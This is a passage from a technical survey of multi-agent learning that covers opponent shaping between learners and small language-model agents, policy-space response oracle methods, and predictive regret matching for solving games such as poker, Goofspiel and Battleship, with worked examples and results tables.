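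Separate experiments tested each step. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to find best responses within a game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it. Two extorters trained together became more cooperative. In two control experiments, agents collapsed into defection when they trained only against other learners or when they knew from the start who their opponent was. Here, playing the best response to an inferred opponent leads to cooperation because it lets the other agent steer the one responding.

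### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applies model-free shaping to language models. Both agents use gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and choose each action by producing a single token. In each trial of the paper's method, ShapeLLM, the agents play five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. One agent, a plain learner, sees the last round's actions and updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, and updates only when the trial ends. The shaper can therefore learn how its play affects the opponent's learning without access to the opponent's parameters.

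After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round, over five random seeds for the shaping runs and five or ten for the baselines.

| Game | Two plain learners (each) | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
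| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, going straight beats an opponent who swerves, but if both go straight, both do disastrously. The shaper committed early to going straight and forced the opponent to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated at a steady level for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation. The Matching Pennies result depended as much on the opponent's weakness as on the shaper, since a player who mixes evenly cannot lose on average. Giving a plain learner the extra summary of past play did not produce these results, so the shaper's longer training horizon mattered.

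Stag Hunt is the closest of these games to the coordination game above. Two players earn the most if both hunt stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Nine in ten pairs of plain learners settled on hare, while every run with a shaper reached stag. The shaper changed its partner's learning and the partner did not try to shape it back, much like the leader and the follower in hierarchical anticipation. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired shapers only with plain learners, so their results don't show whether two language-model shapers would clash as the LOLA riders do. The study also covers only one small model and games with two actions per player.

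Plain learning is a poor default for language models too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models against each other with ordinary reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. The models came to play greedily in all three games, although they started out cooperative. LOLA is infeasible at this scale because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters.

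Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs only each agent's advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent's average. An agent adds a term to the ordinary weight on each of its actions, equal to the opponent's advantage at that moment multiplied by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent that has recently done well therefore reinforces actions that help the opponent, while one that has done badly reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. This rewards reciprocity without simulating the opponent's next step.

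The models trained this way earned higher joint payoffs and resisted greedy opponents in all three games. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a plain learner against it, the learner did not learn to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. Training requires both agents' advantages, so the method suits a developer who controls both sides or can see both rewards, but the trained model needs only its own observations.

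## How does prediction enter the training of a population of policies?

So far, each agent has had a single policy that changed as it learned. Larger training systems often keep their old policies instead of overwriting them, and train each new policy against a mixture of the stored ones. The designer's choice of mixture is in effect a prediction of which opponents the new policy will have to beat.

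### One round of training

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the standard procedure for training a population of policies. It grew out of the double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003 for planning against an adversary. Double oracle computes exact best responses to a Nash equilibrium of the policies found so far, whereas PSRO learns approximate best responses by reinforcement learning and lets the designer choose any rule for mixing the opponents (Bighashdel, Wang et al., 2024, *Policy Space Response Oracles*).

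Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, divide each round into three phases:

1. **Complete.** Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average payoffs in a table, the meta-game.
2. **Solve.** Use the table to choose a probability distribution over the population, the meta-strategy.
3. **Expand.** Train a new policy against opponents drawn from the meta-strategy, and add it to the population.

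The opponents stay fixed during the third phase, so the new policy doesn't have to adapt to changing opponents as it trains. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) stress in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that the payoff table is only a model of the real game. It covers a small part of the possible policies, and its entries come from noisy simulations.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) analyses Rock Paper Scissors with a fourth move, here called Edge, that beats each of the others by only 2/5. The table gives each row move's payoff against each column move.

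| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| Edge | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to play Edge. In a real application each move would be a complete policy, such as a way of playing poker, and the designer would not know the full table in advance. Suppose both players start with only Rock and use a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game as the meta-strategy:

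1. With only Rock in the population, the target is Rock. Paper earns 1 against it and Edge earns 2/5, so the players add Paper.
2. Paper beats Rock, so the meta-game's equilibrium is all Paper. Scissors earns 1 against it, so the players add Scissors.
3. The equilibrium of Rock, Paper and Scissors is an even mixture. Those three moves earn 0 against it and Edge earns 2/5, so the players add Edge.
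4. The equilibrium is now all Edge. No move earns more than 0 against it, and the procedure stops.

### Whom to train against

The meta-strategy determines what the new policy learns. The next table shows which move the players add in each round of the same game under three common rules.

| Round | Latest policy only | Uniform mixture | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Paper | Paper |
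| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock | Edge | Edge |
| 4 | Paper | Edge | finished |

Players who train only against the latest policy cycle through Rock, Paper and Scissors forever and never find Edge, because each of those three moves has a counter that earns 1. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* measures a related problem in independent learners, which train against whatever the others currently do. Their policies come to depend on the particular partners they trained with, and more so when agents can observe less of their environment.

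Training against the uniform mixture is fictitious play, since the mixture averages all past responses. It leads to Edge in round 3, but Rock and two copies of Paper stay in the mixture, so the mixture's exploitability falls below 0.01 only once the population holds 118 copies of Edge. A designer can avoid this delay by training against the uniform mixture and then computing an equilibrium of the finished population.

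Training against the Nash equilibrium risks overfitting, because the new policy never plays against opponents that the current equilibrium leaves out, and that equilibrium may differ greatly from that of the full game. In round 2, for example, the equilibrium is all Paper, so the players learn Scissors. If the target had been 35% Rock and 65% Paper, they would have learned Edge and finished a round earlier. Bighashdel and colleagues add that in games that are not zero-sum, training may also overfit to one equilibrium among several.

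As a remedy, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* uses projected replicator dynamics, which gives every policy a minimum probability. Other methods blend the equilibrium with a uniform mixture or with earlier targets, or stop the equilibrium calculation early. Some learn the rule for choosing the mixture, as the next section describes.

All these targets contain only policies that the opponent already has. Anticipatory fictitious play also includes the move the opponent is about to add.

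### A target that is too selective

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) introduced a more selective rule, the rectified Nash response. Each policy with positive probability in the equilibrium gets its own target, made up of only the opponents it beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. The aim is to build a varied population of specialists that each extend their own strengths.

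In the four-move game, this rule fails in round 3. The equilibrium over Rock, Paper and Scissors gives them equal weight, so Rock trains against half Rock and half Scissors. Against this target, Rock earns 1/2, Edge 2/5, Paper 0 and Scissors −1/2, so the best response is Rock. By symmetry, Paper and Scissors are also the best responses to their own targets. Training finds no new policy and stops, although Edge would earn 2/5 against any mixture of the three.

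The rule removes Rock's losses to Paper from the target, which makes Rock look better than Edge. Any winning margin below 1/2 would have the same effect. McAleer and colleagues also found that rectified training rarely converged in random matrix games. Muller and colleagues found that it failed in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker.

Muller and colleagues built a similar counterexample for α-Rank, another rule for choosing the meta-strategy. α-Rank weights each policy by the share of time a walker would spend there if it usually moved from a policy to one that beats it and occasionally stepped back. In their game, a policy X beats each of the other four, A, B, C and D, by a tiny margin, while those four win and lose large amounts against each other. Starting from C, training adds D, then A, then B. The best response to the resulting mixture is C, because its large win over B outweighs its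 other results. C is already in the population, so training stops without finding X.

The solution keeps the meta-strategy as the target but changes the response, so that the new policy must beat as much of the meta-strategy as possible, whatever the margin. X beats all of it, while the next-best policy beats only half, so training finds X.

### How many policies a population may need

Double oracle always finishes in a finite zero-sum game, because every round before the last adds a new policy for at least one player. But the number of possible policies can be enormous. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description.

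In the main example, each player picks a number from 0 to n − 1. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the largest number. If both populations contain the numbers from 0 to M, the equilibrium of the meta-game is for both players to pick M. The best response is M + 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. The players therefore move up one number per round.

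The game has a short description because the players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With k digits there are 2^k numbers, but the number of states grows only in proportion to k. Twenty digits give about a million numbers, and double oracle needs at least about 350,000 rounds on average when it starts from random numbers.

This example does not depend on how ties are broken, because every equilibrium and best response along the way is unique. For games where both players see the full state, the proof assumes the worst possible choice among tied best responses. For tree-shaped games, such as poker, it also assumes the worst starting policies and meta-strategies. Zhang and Sandholm show that adding a new policy only if it improves the payoff by some minimum amount would not speed up most of their examples. In practice, double oracle methods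 have done much better than these worst cases, often reaching strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds.

A better meta-strategy would not help in the number game. If j is the highest number in the target, j + 1 earns more than any number above it, so no mixture of existing policies has a best response above M + 1. To climb faster, a new policy has to train against an opponent that is not yet in the population.

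A more general limit applies to rules that use only the payoff table, including the three listed above. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for each such rule and each game size, there is a game, which depends on the rule, where PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add every policy. It also proves that a different rule can solve the same game in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of policies that the equilibrium mixes. The faster rule needs payoffs from outside the population, and the methods below get such information in different ways.

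### Starting before the opponents are ready

PSRO trains its policies one after another, so it gains little from extra computers. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* proposed a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies. The designer fixes the number of levels in advance, and all levels train at once, each against periodically refreshed copies of the levels below it. For n players with K policies each, the parallel version's storage grows only as n²K², while the full payoff table has K^n entries.

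McAleer and colleagues found that deep cognitive hierarchies almost never converged in random matrix games, even with exact best responses. After the lower levels had stopped improving, small random differences in the estimated equilibrium kept changing their best responses, which changed the target of every level above. Training did converge when the learning rate shrank gradually, but it could be slow.

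Pipeline PSRO, their alternative, separates finished policies from unfinished ones:

- The lowest unfinished policy trains against the equilibrium of the finished policies.
- Each higher unfinished policy trains against the equilibrium of all the policies below it, including those that are still changing.
- When the lowest unfinished policy stops improving, it joins the finished ones for good. The next policy takes its place, and a new one starts at the top.

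In Pipeline PSRO, the higher policies train against a forecast of the population they will face later, made up of the opponents' next best responses in their current, half-trained state. If the forecast is wrong, a policy loses some of its head start, but the error does not enter the population, because every policy completes its training against finished opponents. With exact best responses, Pipeline PSRO therefore adds the same kind of policies as double oracle and converges in every two-player zero-sum game. In the number game, a second worker could already have reached M + 2 when the first finished M + 1. Each round would take less time, but the population would still need just as many policies.

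The speed-up should be smaller than the number of workers, since the higher policies spend part of their time training against opponents that are still changing. McAleer and colleagues compared methods with three workers each in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as soon as a version in which every worker trained against the same finished opponents. McAleer and colleagues also tested Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and roughly 10^50 possible lines of play. After 820,000 games of training, it won 71% of its games on average against the existing programs, and at least 65% against each one.

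### Adjusting the mixture as the response trains

Designers usually stop PSRO long before it converges, and the meta-strategy at that point can be worse than an earlier one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a three-action game. The second action beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If both players start with the first action, each has an exploitability of 1. Double oracle then adds the second action and puts all the probability on it. The third action can beat this strategy by 2, so exploitability has doubled after one round of training.

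Anytime double oracle instead chooses each player's mixture from that player's own population, assuming that the opponent can respond with any policy in the full game. In the example, the least exploitable mixture plays the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The second and third actions each earn 2/3 against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3. Exploitability never rises between rounds, because the population only grows and a player can always reuse its previous mixture.

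In the four-move game, this choice finds Edge a round earlier than double oracle does. With Rock and Paper in the population, the least exploitable mixtures play Rock between 30% and 40% of the time. Edge is the best response to any mixture strictly inside this range.

The exact method solves a game against every possible opponent policy, which is infeasible in large games. Anytime PSRO approximates it by training two things together for each player:

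1. The opponent's best response takes some reinforcement-learning steps against the player's current mixture.
2. A no-regret rule, whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time, gives more weight to the policies in the mixture that do well against this response.

In Anytime PSRO, the mixture adapts to the opponent's unfinished response, which serves as a prediction of the opponent's next policy. In the neural-network experiments, the mixture changed once for every ten updates of the response. Anytime PSRO also needs no payoff table, which took 3,000 games per pair of policies in the ordinary PSRO runs on Leduc poker.

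The guarantees weaken as the method becomes more practical. The exact version reaches an equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are pure strategies, if it adds a new best response whenever one exists. It can get stuck if several responses are equally good and it keeps choosing one it already has. A version that finds each least exploitable mixture to within an error of ε can raise exploitability by at most 2ε per round. The reinforcement-learning version has no guarantee, because a response whose training is stopped early may be far from the best.

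In experiments, Anytime PSRO's exploitability still tended to fall steadily. It did better than PSRO in Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two ended up with similar exploitability, but PSRO's fluctuated much more. The widest gap was in a game with continuous actions, where Anytime PSRO did better throughout and PSRO took about 5 million games to become no more exploitable than its random starting policy.

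### Adding a mixed policy

Even with a well-chosen target, a method that adds only pure best responses may need many policies. In a six-action version of the ring game described earlier, it must add all six actions before it can play the even mixture. A single policy that mixes the six actions evenly would be enough.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, extend Anytime PSRO by training such a mixed policy in each round. Three things now learn together:

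- The opponent's best response trains against the player's mixture, as before.
- An additional policy trains to beat that best response.
- The no-regret rule adjusts the mixture, which includes the additional policy while it is still training.

In each round, the player trains an additional policy alongside its ordinary best response. The additional policy responds to the opponent's predicted response, as in anticipatory fictitious play. The opponent's best response trains against a mixture containing the additional policy, so the two keep reacting to each other. At the end of the round, the player adds its ordinary best response to its population, along with the additional policy's average over the round, which is a mixed policy.

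The additional policy can learn from the games that the best response already plays, so the method needs more computation than Anytime PSRO but no more games. The method had lower exploitability than Anytime PSRO and PSRO in Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship, a small Goofspiel game and repeated Rock Paper Scissors, and its advantage was clearest in the first few rounds. When McAleer and colleagues added the final version of the additional policy instead of its average, the method still did better than Anytime PSRO, but by less.

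No theorem ensures that the averaged policy comes close to an equilibrium. A useless additional policy also makes the mixture harder to learn, because it gives the no-regret rule one more option, and that option keeps changing. Self-Play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. The experiments therefore switched to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, without a principled way to choose when.

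### Scoring a policy by what it does for the population

All the methods so far choose a target, train a response to it and add the result without checking whether it improves the population. Global PSRO, from Zhang and colleagues, trains several candidates and checks each one. It uses population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can reach. Each round has four steps:

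1. Choose a set of mixtures, one by a standard rule such as Nash and the rest at random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. One neural network, which takes the mixture as an input, produces all the responses.
3. Add each candidate to the population provisionally and estimate the population exploitability that would result. The estimate comes from the same kind of process as in Anytime PSRO, with a mixture and an opponent's response adapting to each other.
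4. Keep the best candidate, together with the opponent's response from its evaluation.

The prediction here is how exploitable the population will be after a candidate policy is added. The four-move game shows why comparing candidates helps. With Rock and Paper in the population, the best response to a target mixture of the two is Scissors if the mixture contains less than 30% Rock, Edge if it contains between 30% and 40%, and Paper if it contains more than 40%. Adding Scissors would leave the population's exploitability at 2/5, while adding Edge would reduce it to 0. A random mixture of Rock and Paper leads to Edge one time in ten, so a larger set of candidates is more likely to include it.

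Zhang and colleagues add a penalty when the evaluation gives the candidate almost no weight in the mixture, because its estimated score can then be misleading. If best responses and evaluations are exact and ties go to the candidate from the standard rule, Global PSRO keeps that rule's convergence guarantee. They also prove that it can escape some of the worst cases described earlier. When the equilibrium is a single policy and there are many candidates, it needs at most about four additions on average, while a rule based on the payoff table might need to add every policy.

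The next table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. All methods had the same number of game steps, including those Global PSRO used to evaluate candidates. NeuPL (neural population learning) stores a whole population in one network.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
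| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

Global PSRO finished with about a quarter of the exploitability of Anytime PSRO. Anytime PSRO was well ahead of PSRO with Nash early in training but had lost its advantage by the end. Projected replicator dynamics, which is meant to prevent overfitting, did worst. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with Nash was slightly better than Global PSRO, probably because a small population soon covers most of such a small game.

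NeuPL also shares a network across policies, so sharing explains little of the gain. Most of the advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained only the standard candidate or picked a candidate at random. Using exact scores instead of estimates brought only a modest further improvement, so the estimates were already accurate enough to rank the candidates.

### One set of games for both players

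In ordinary PSRO, each player trains its best response in its own set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games in which both players follow their meta-strategies, and train both responses on that data. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

The recorded games come only from the current meta-strategies, but a good response may need actions that those strategies rarely take. The shared data were enough in Kuhn poker, where the meta-strategies covered the whole game, but in Leduc poker progress stalled at a higher exploitability than PSRO reached. A cautious version, in which a player departs from its meta-strategy only where there are enough data, did better but still fell well short of PSRO.

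The most successful fix was targeted exploration. With probability δ, each player acts according to the best response it is currently training, and otherwise it follows its meta-strategy. Each player therefore trains against

(1 − δ) × the opponent's meta-strategy + δ × the opponent's upcoming best response.

This is a forecast inside the oracle, the part of PSRO that trains the response. It has the same form as the target in anticipatory fictitious play, where the weight on the predicted move falls to about 1% after 100 rounds. In Leduc poker, targeted exploration worked best with a constant weight of 50%. Exploration with random actions worked best at 10%, and above 40% it was worse than no exploration.

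In 100 rounds of training on Leduc poker, PSRO used 2 million games, while the joint method with targeted exploration used 1 million and came close to PSRO's accuracy. The joint method also improved faster in the early rounds, which Bighashdel and colleagues attribute to the forecast. Training separate responses in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and required about 100,000 more games. In three simulated environments with continuous movement, the two methods reached similar accuracy.

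The theoretical guarantee does not explain these results. If each player finds a response within ε of the best one against the altered target, the final meta-strategy is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the added error is R. No player can gain more than R by changing policy, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

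The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the forecast. Targeted exploration introduces both players' upcoming responses at once. A player's own upcoming response provides data on the actions it is considering, while the opponent's provides the forecast. Letting only one player explore at a time would have separated these effects.

### Do the two kinds of prediction overlap?

Anytime PSRO uses a prediction to choose the meta-strategy, and targeted exploration uses one to train the response. Both predictions concern the opponent's next best response, so a system that uses one method might gain little from adding the other. Bighashdel and colleagues used projected replicator dynamics as the meta-strategy rule in all their PSRO runs, so their results do not show whether targeted exploration would still help with a rule that already anticipates the opponent.

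The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Self-Play PSRO* that kept the additional policy, which trains against the opponent's best response, but replaced the adapting mixture with a fixed Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. Performance became much worse. With a fixed mixture, the opponent's response soon settles, and the additional policy settles on a single pure answer to it, so its average is also a pure policy. The two predictions depended on each other, because the additional policy explored a range of answers only while the mixture kept moving. In some games, though, the versions with a fixed mixture eventually reached lower exploitability, because they computed equilibria exactly instead of learning them.

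Global PSRO adds an Anytime-style response in every round, yet it lost most of its advantage when it no longer compared candidates. This is indirect evidence that choosing among several additions helps even when the method already anticipates the opponent's response.

A forecast inside the oracle can also produce responses that no meta-strategy can. In the number game, the best response to any mixture of existing policies is M + 1 or lower. Suppose each player trains against M with probability 1 − δ and against the response the opponent is still training with probability δ. If the opponent has reached M + 1, then M + 1 earns 2 − 2δ and M + 2 earns 1 + δ. M + 2 is therefore better when δ > 1/3, and the two players' responses can overtake each other many times in a single round.

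The same forecast can harm training in the four-move game. With Rock, Paper and Scissors in the population, ordinary double oracle finds Edge. But if the opponent's unfinished response is Rock, Paper earns δ against the altered target and Edge earns 2/5. Above δ = 2/5, each player switches to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock, and neither finds Edge. This assumes that each player moves to an exact best response to the other's latest version; learners that change gradually might escape the cycle. Under this assumption, the weight of one half that worked best in Leduc poker would speed up training in the number game but prevent players from ever reaching equilibrium in the four-move game.

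## How accurate must the prediction be, and how much does it contribute?

A designer who adds a forecast to training must choose how much weight to give it. The weight can shrink over time, as in anticipatory fictitious play, or stay constant, as in targeted exploration. The right weight depends on how often the forecast is right and how much harm a wrong one does. Regret matching is a good setting for measuring both, because the forecast there is a single added term that researchers can shrink or remove.

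### Regret matching

After each round, a player using regret matching calculates how much more each action would have earned than the mixture it played. It adds these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each action. In the next round, it plays only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it can play all actions with equal probability. Regret matching has no step size to tune.

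Suppose a player in Rock Paper Scissors starts with an even mixture and the opponent plays Rock. Rock would have earned 0, Paper 1 and Scissors −1, while the mixture earned 0, so the regrets are 0, 1 and −1. Only Paper has a positive total, so the player switches to Paper. The opponent now plays Scissors and the player loses 1. Rock would have earned 1 and Scissors 0, so this round's regrets are 2, 0 and 1. The totals are now 2 for Rock, 1 for Paper and 0 for Scissors, so the player's third move is Rock with probability 2/3 and Paper with probability 1/3.

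A popular variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the example, Scissors' total is reset from −1 to 0 after the first round, so the totals after the second are 2, 1 and 1. The player then mixes Rock, Paper and Scissors in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) attributes much better results in practice to the reset, which lets an action that did badly for a long time be played again as soon as it starts to do well.

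### Games with many decisions

A poker strategy has to cover every hand and every sequence of bets, so a payoff table of complete strategies would be far too large. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead runs a small regret matcher at each information set, a group of situations the player cannot tell apart because it cannot see the opponent's cards. CFR values an action by the payoff it leads to, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would bring the game to that point if the player were trying to get there. The player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its regrets at the information sets, so if every matcher keeps its regret low, the whole strategy has low regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies then converge to an equilibrium.

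CFR+, a version of CFR, uses regret matching+, updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. The program that nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015 used it. The guaranteed error bound for CFR+ still shrinks only as 1/√T over T rounds.

### Adding a forecast

*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) presents a predictive form of regret matching+. Before each round, the player adds a guess of the coming regrets to its regret totals and chooses its mixed strategy from the result. After the round, it discards the guess and adds the real regrets. The usual guess is that the last round's regrets will repeat, so the latest regrets count twice, much as in the optimistic gradient method. The player computes nothing about the opponent, and the extra step takes almost no time.

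The next table continues the example. After two rounds, the totals are 2, 1 and 1 and the latest regrets are 2, 0 and 1. Adding the latest regrets to the totals in full gives 4, 1 and 2, and adding half of them gives 3, 1 and 1.5. The last three columns show what each mixture earns on average in round 3.

| Forecast | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Opponent repeats Scissors | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper |
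|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Half | 55%, 18%, 27% | 0.36 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Full | 57%, 14%, 29% | 0.43 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

The forecast pays off if the opponent does what it did last time, and costs something if the opponent does anything else.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Farina and colleagues prove that the player's regret after T rounds is at most

√2 · √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_T²),

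where e_t is the distance between the regrets that the player guessed for round t and the regrets it then observed. If the errors stay about the same size, the bound grows with √T, and the average strategies have the same 1/√T guarantee as without a forecast. If the errors shrink so fast that their squares add up to a finite number, regret never exceeds a constant and the rate improves to 1/T.

If the forecast is exact except for J occasions when the regrets jump by a distance D, the formula also shows that regret is at most √2 · D · √J, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 jumps give a bound ten times lower than a jump in every round. Because the errors are squared, one jump adds as much to their sum as 100 errors a tenth of its size. A player can also make its own forecast less accurate by changing its mixture. Its regrets compare each action with what the mixture earned,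 so they change even if the opponent's policy stays fixed.

A forecast with the wrong sign is worse than no forecast. *Asynchronous Predictive Counterfactual Regret Minimization+ Algorithm in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions whose regrets are 1 and −1 in one round and −1 and 1 in the next. Using the first round's regrets as the forecast for the second gives a squared error of 8. A player without a forecast in effect guesses 0 and 0, which gives a squared error of 2.

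Their paper also gives a version of the bound that weights the forecast by w, from 0 for no forecast to 1 for a full one. The error in each round is the distance between the new regrets and w times the old ones. The squared error is (1 − w)² times the squared size of the regrets if they repeat exactly, and (1 + w)² times that size if they reverse. If they reverse in a fraction f of the rounds and repeat in the rest, the bound is lowest at w = 1 − 2f.

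| Weight w | Squared error if regrets repeat | Squared error if they reverse | The forecast lowers the bound if reversals are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 42% of rounds |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 37.5% of rounds |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 25% of rounds |

A forecast given full weight therefore has to be right at least three times out of four to help, while one given half weight can be wrong more than a third of the time and still help. These thresholds apply to an upper bound on regret, not to regret itself. They also assume that regrets either repeat or reverse, whereas real regrets usually change by degrees. They still show why a forecast can be less accurate and still help if it is given less weight.

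### Where prediction was faster

Farina and colleagues put predictive regret matching+ inside CFR and tested it on 18 games. They compared it with CFR+ and with discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early rounds. The gain varied enormously:

- In Battleship and in a pursuit game where one player tries to catch the other, the predictive method was ahead by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 rounds and by about ten after 2,000.
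- In Goofspiel it was ahead by a factor of roughly three to ten.
- In Kuhn poker it was the fastest method.
- In Liar's Dice, a game of bluffing about hidden dice, it only matched discounted CFR.
- In Leduc poker it was slightly faster than CFR+, and in the final betting round of a real Texas hold'em hand it was about level with CFR+. Discounted CFR beat it in both.

The gain was larger when the forecast was more accurate. The average error quickly became tiny in Battleship and the pursuit game, and was about 0.00001 in Goofspiel and about 0.001 in the Texas hold'em endgame. Meng and colleagues found the same contrast, with accumulated error falling fast in Battleship and slowly in Leduc poker.

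Accurate forecasts speed up convergence, but fast convergence also makes forecasts accurate, because players close to equilibrium change their strategies little and their last regrets are a good guide to the next ones. The correlation between accuracy and speed therefore doesn't prove that accuracy causes speed. Changing only the weight on the forecast within the same game is a clearer test.

### Smaller forecasts

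Meng and colleagues compared full prediction with two methods that give the prediction a smaller weight. One adjusts the weight during training, and the other fixes it at one third, which takes a one-line change to the code. They ran both for 5,000 rounds on nine small games and two larger Texas hold'em endgames. Both methods did clearly better than full prediction in most of the games. In the smallest Goofspiel game and in Battleship, where full predictions quickly become accurate, they performed about the same as full prediction. In the Texas hold'em endgames, the smaller weights cut the final exploitability by about 30%, although discounted CFR was still better there. The adaptive method was only slightly ahead of the fixed one, so most of the benefit came from reducing the weight rather than adapting it.

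Meng and colleagues chose a weight of one third from a worst-case calculation. With the weight written as 1/(1 + α), another of their regret bounds is, in the worst case, proportional to the square root of 4/(1 + α) + α. They minimised a slightly larger expression, 4/α + α, which is smallest at α = 2, giving a weight of one third. Minimising the original expression gives α = 1, a weight of one half. The original expression equals 4 with full prediction, 3.33 at a weight of one third and 3 at one half. Worst-case reasoning can't justify using a forecast at all, because under the bound in the previous table the worst case is a reversal in every round, and the best weight is then zero. The case for prediction rests on games in which regrets mostly repeat.

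Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) also arrived at a weight of one half, by a different method, in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*. They studied players who update in turn, as most practical solvers do, and looked for a condition on each player that guarantees a rate of 1/T for the average strategies. Regret matching+ meets this condition when its forecast has weight one half, and they prove that no other fixed weight meets it against every possible sequence of payoffs.

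The reason is that regret matching sets the strategy using only the proportions between the totals, so when the totals are small, a small regret can change the strategy sharply. If the totals are 100 and 0, adding regrets of −0.1 and 0.1 leaves the player on the first action 99.9% of the time. If the totals are 0.1 and 0, the same regrets switch the player entirely to the second action. For any weight above one half, Nguyen and colleagues construct a sequence in which the payoffs and the totals shrink by the same factor in each block of rounds. The proportions are unaffected by this factor, so the strategies repeat the same cycle forever. For weights below one half, they construct a sequence in which the payoffs hardly change but their measure of regret still grows with √T.

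*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) addresses the same problem more directly by using a full forecast, adjusted so that the overall size of the totals never falls. Other researchers smoothed the updates or added a trial step. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) notes that some of these stabilised methods need parameter tuning, which removes one of regret matching's main attractions. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, two of the stabilised methods converged much more slowly than plain full prediction, despite their better guarantees.

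In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of CFR on 15 games, half-weight forecasts reached a given exploitability sooner than full forecasts in most comparisons, and sooner than the method with non-shrinking totals in most games. But the uniqueness result covers sequences chosen by an arbitrary adversary, so other weights may still converge in self-play, where both players use the same rule. No one has proved in general that full prediction with alternating updates converges, yet it is among the fastest methods in practice. It is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first program to play better than humans at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

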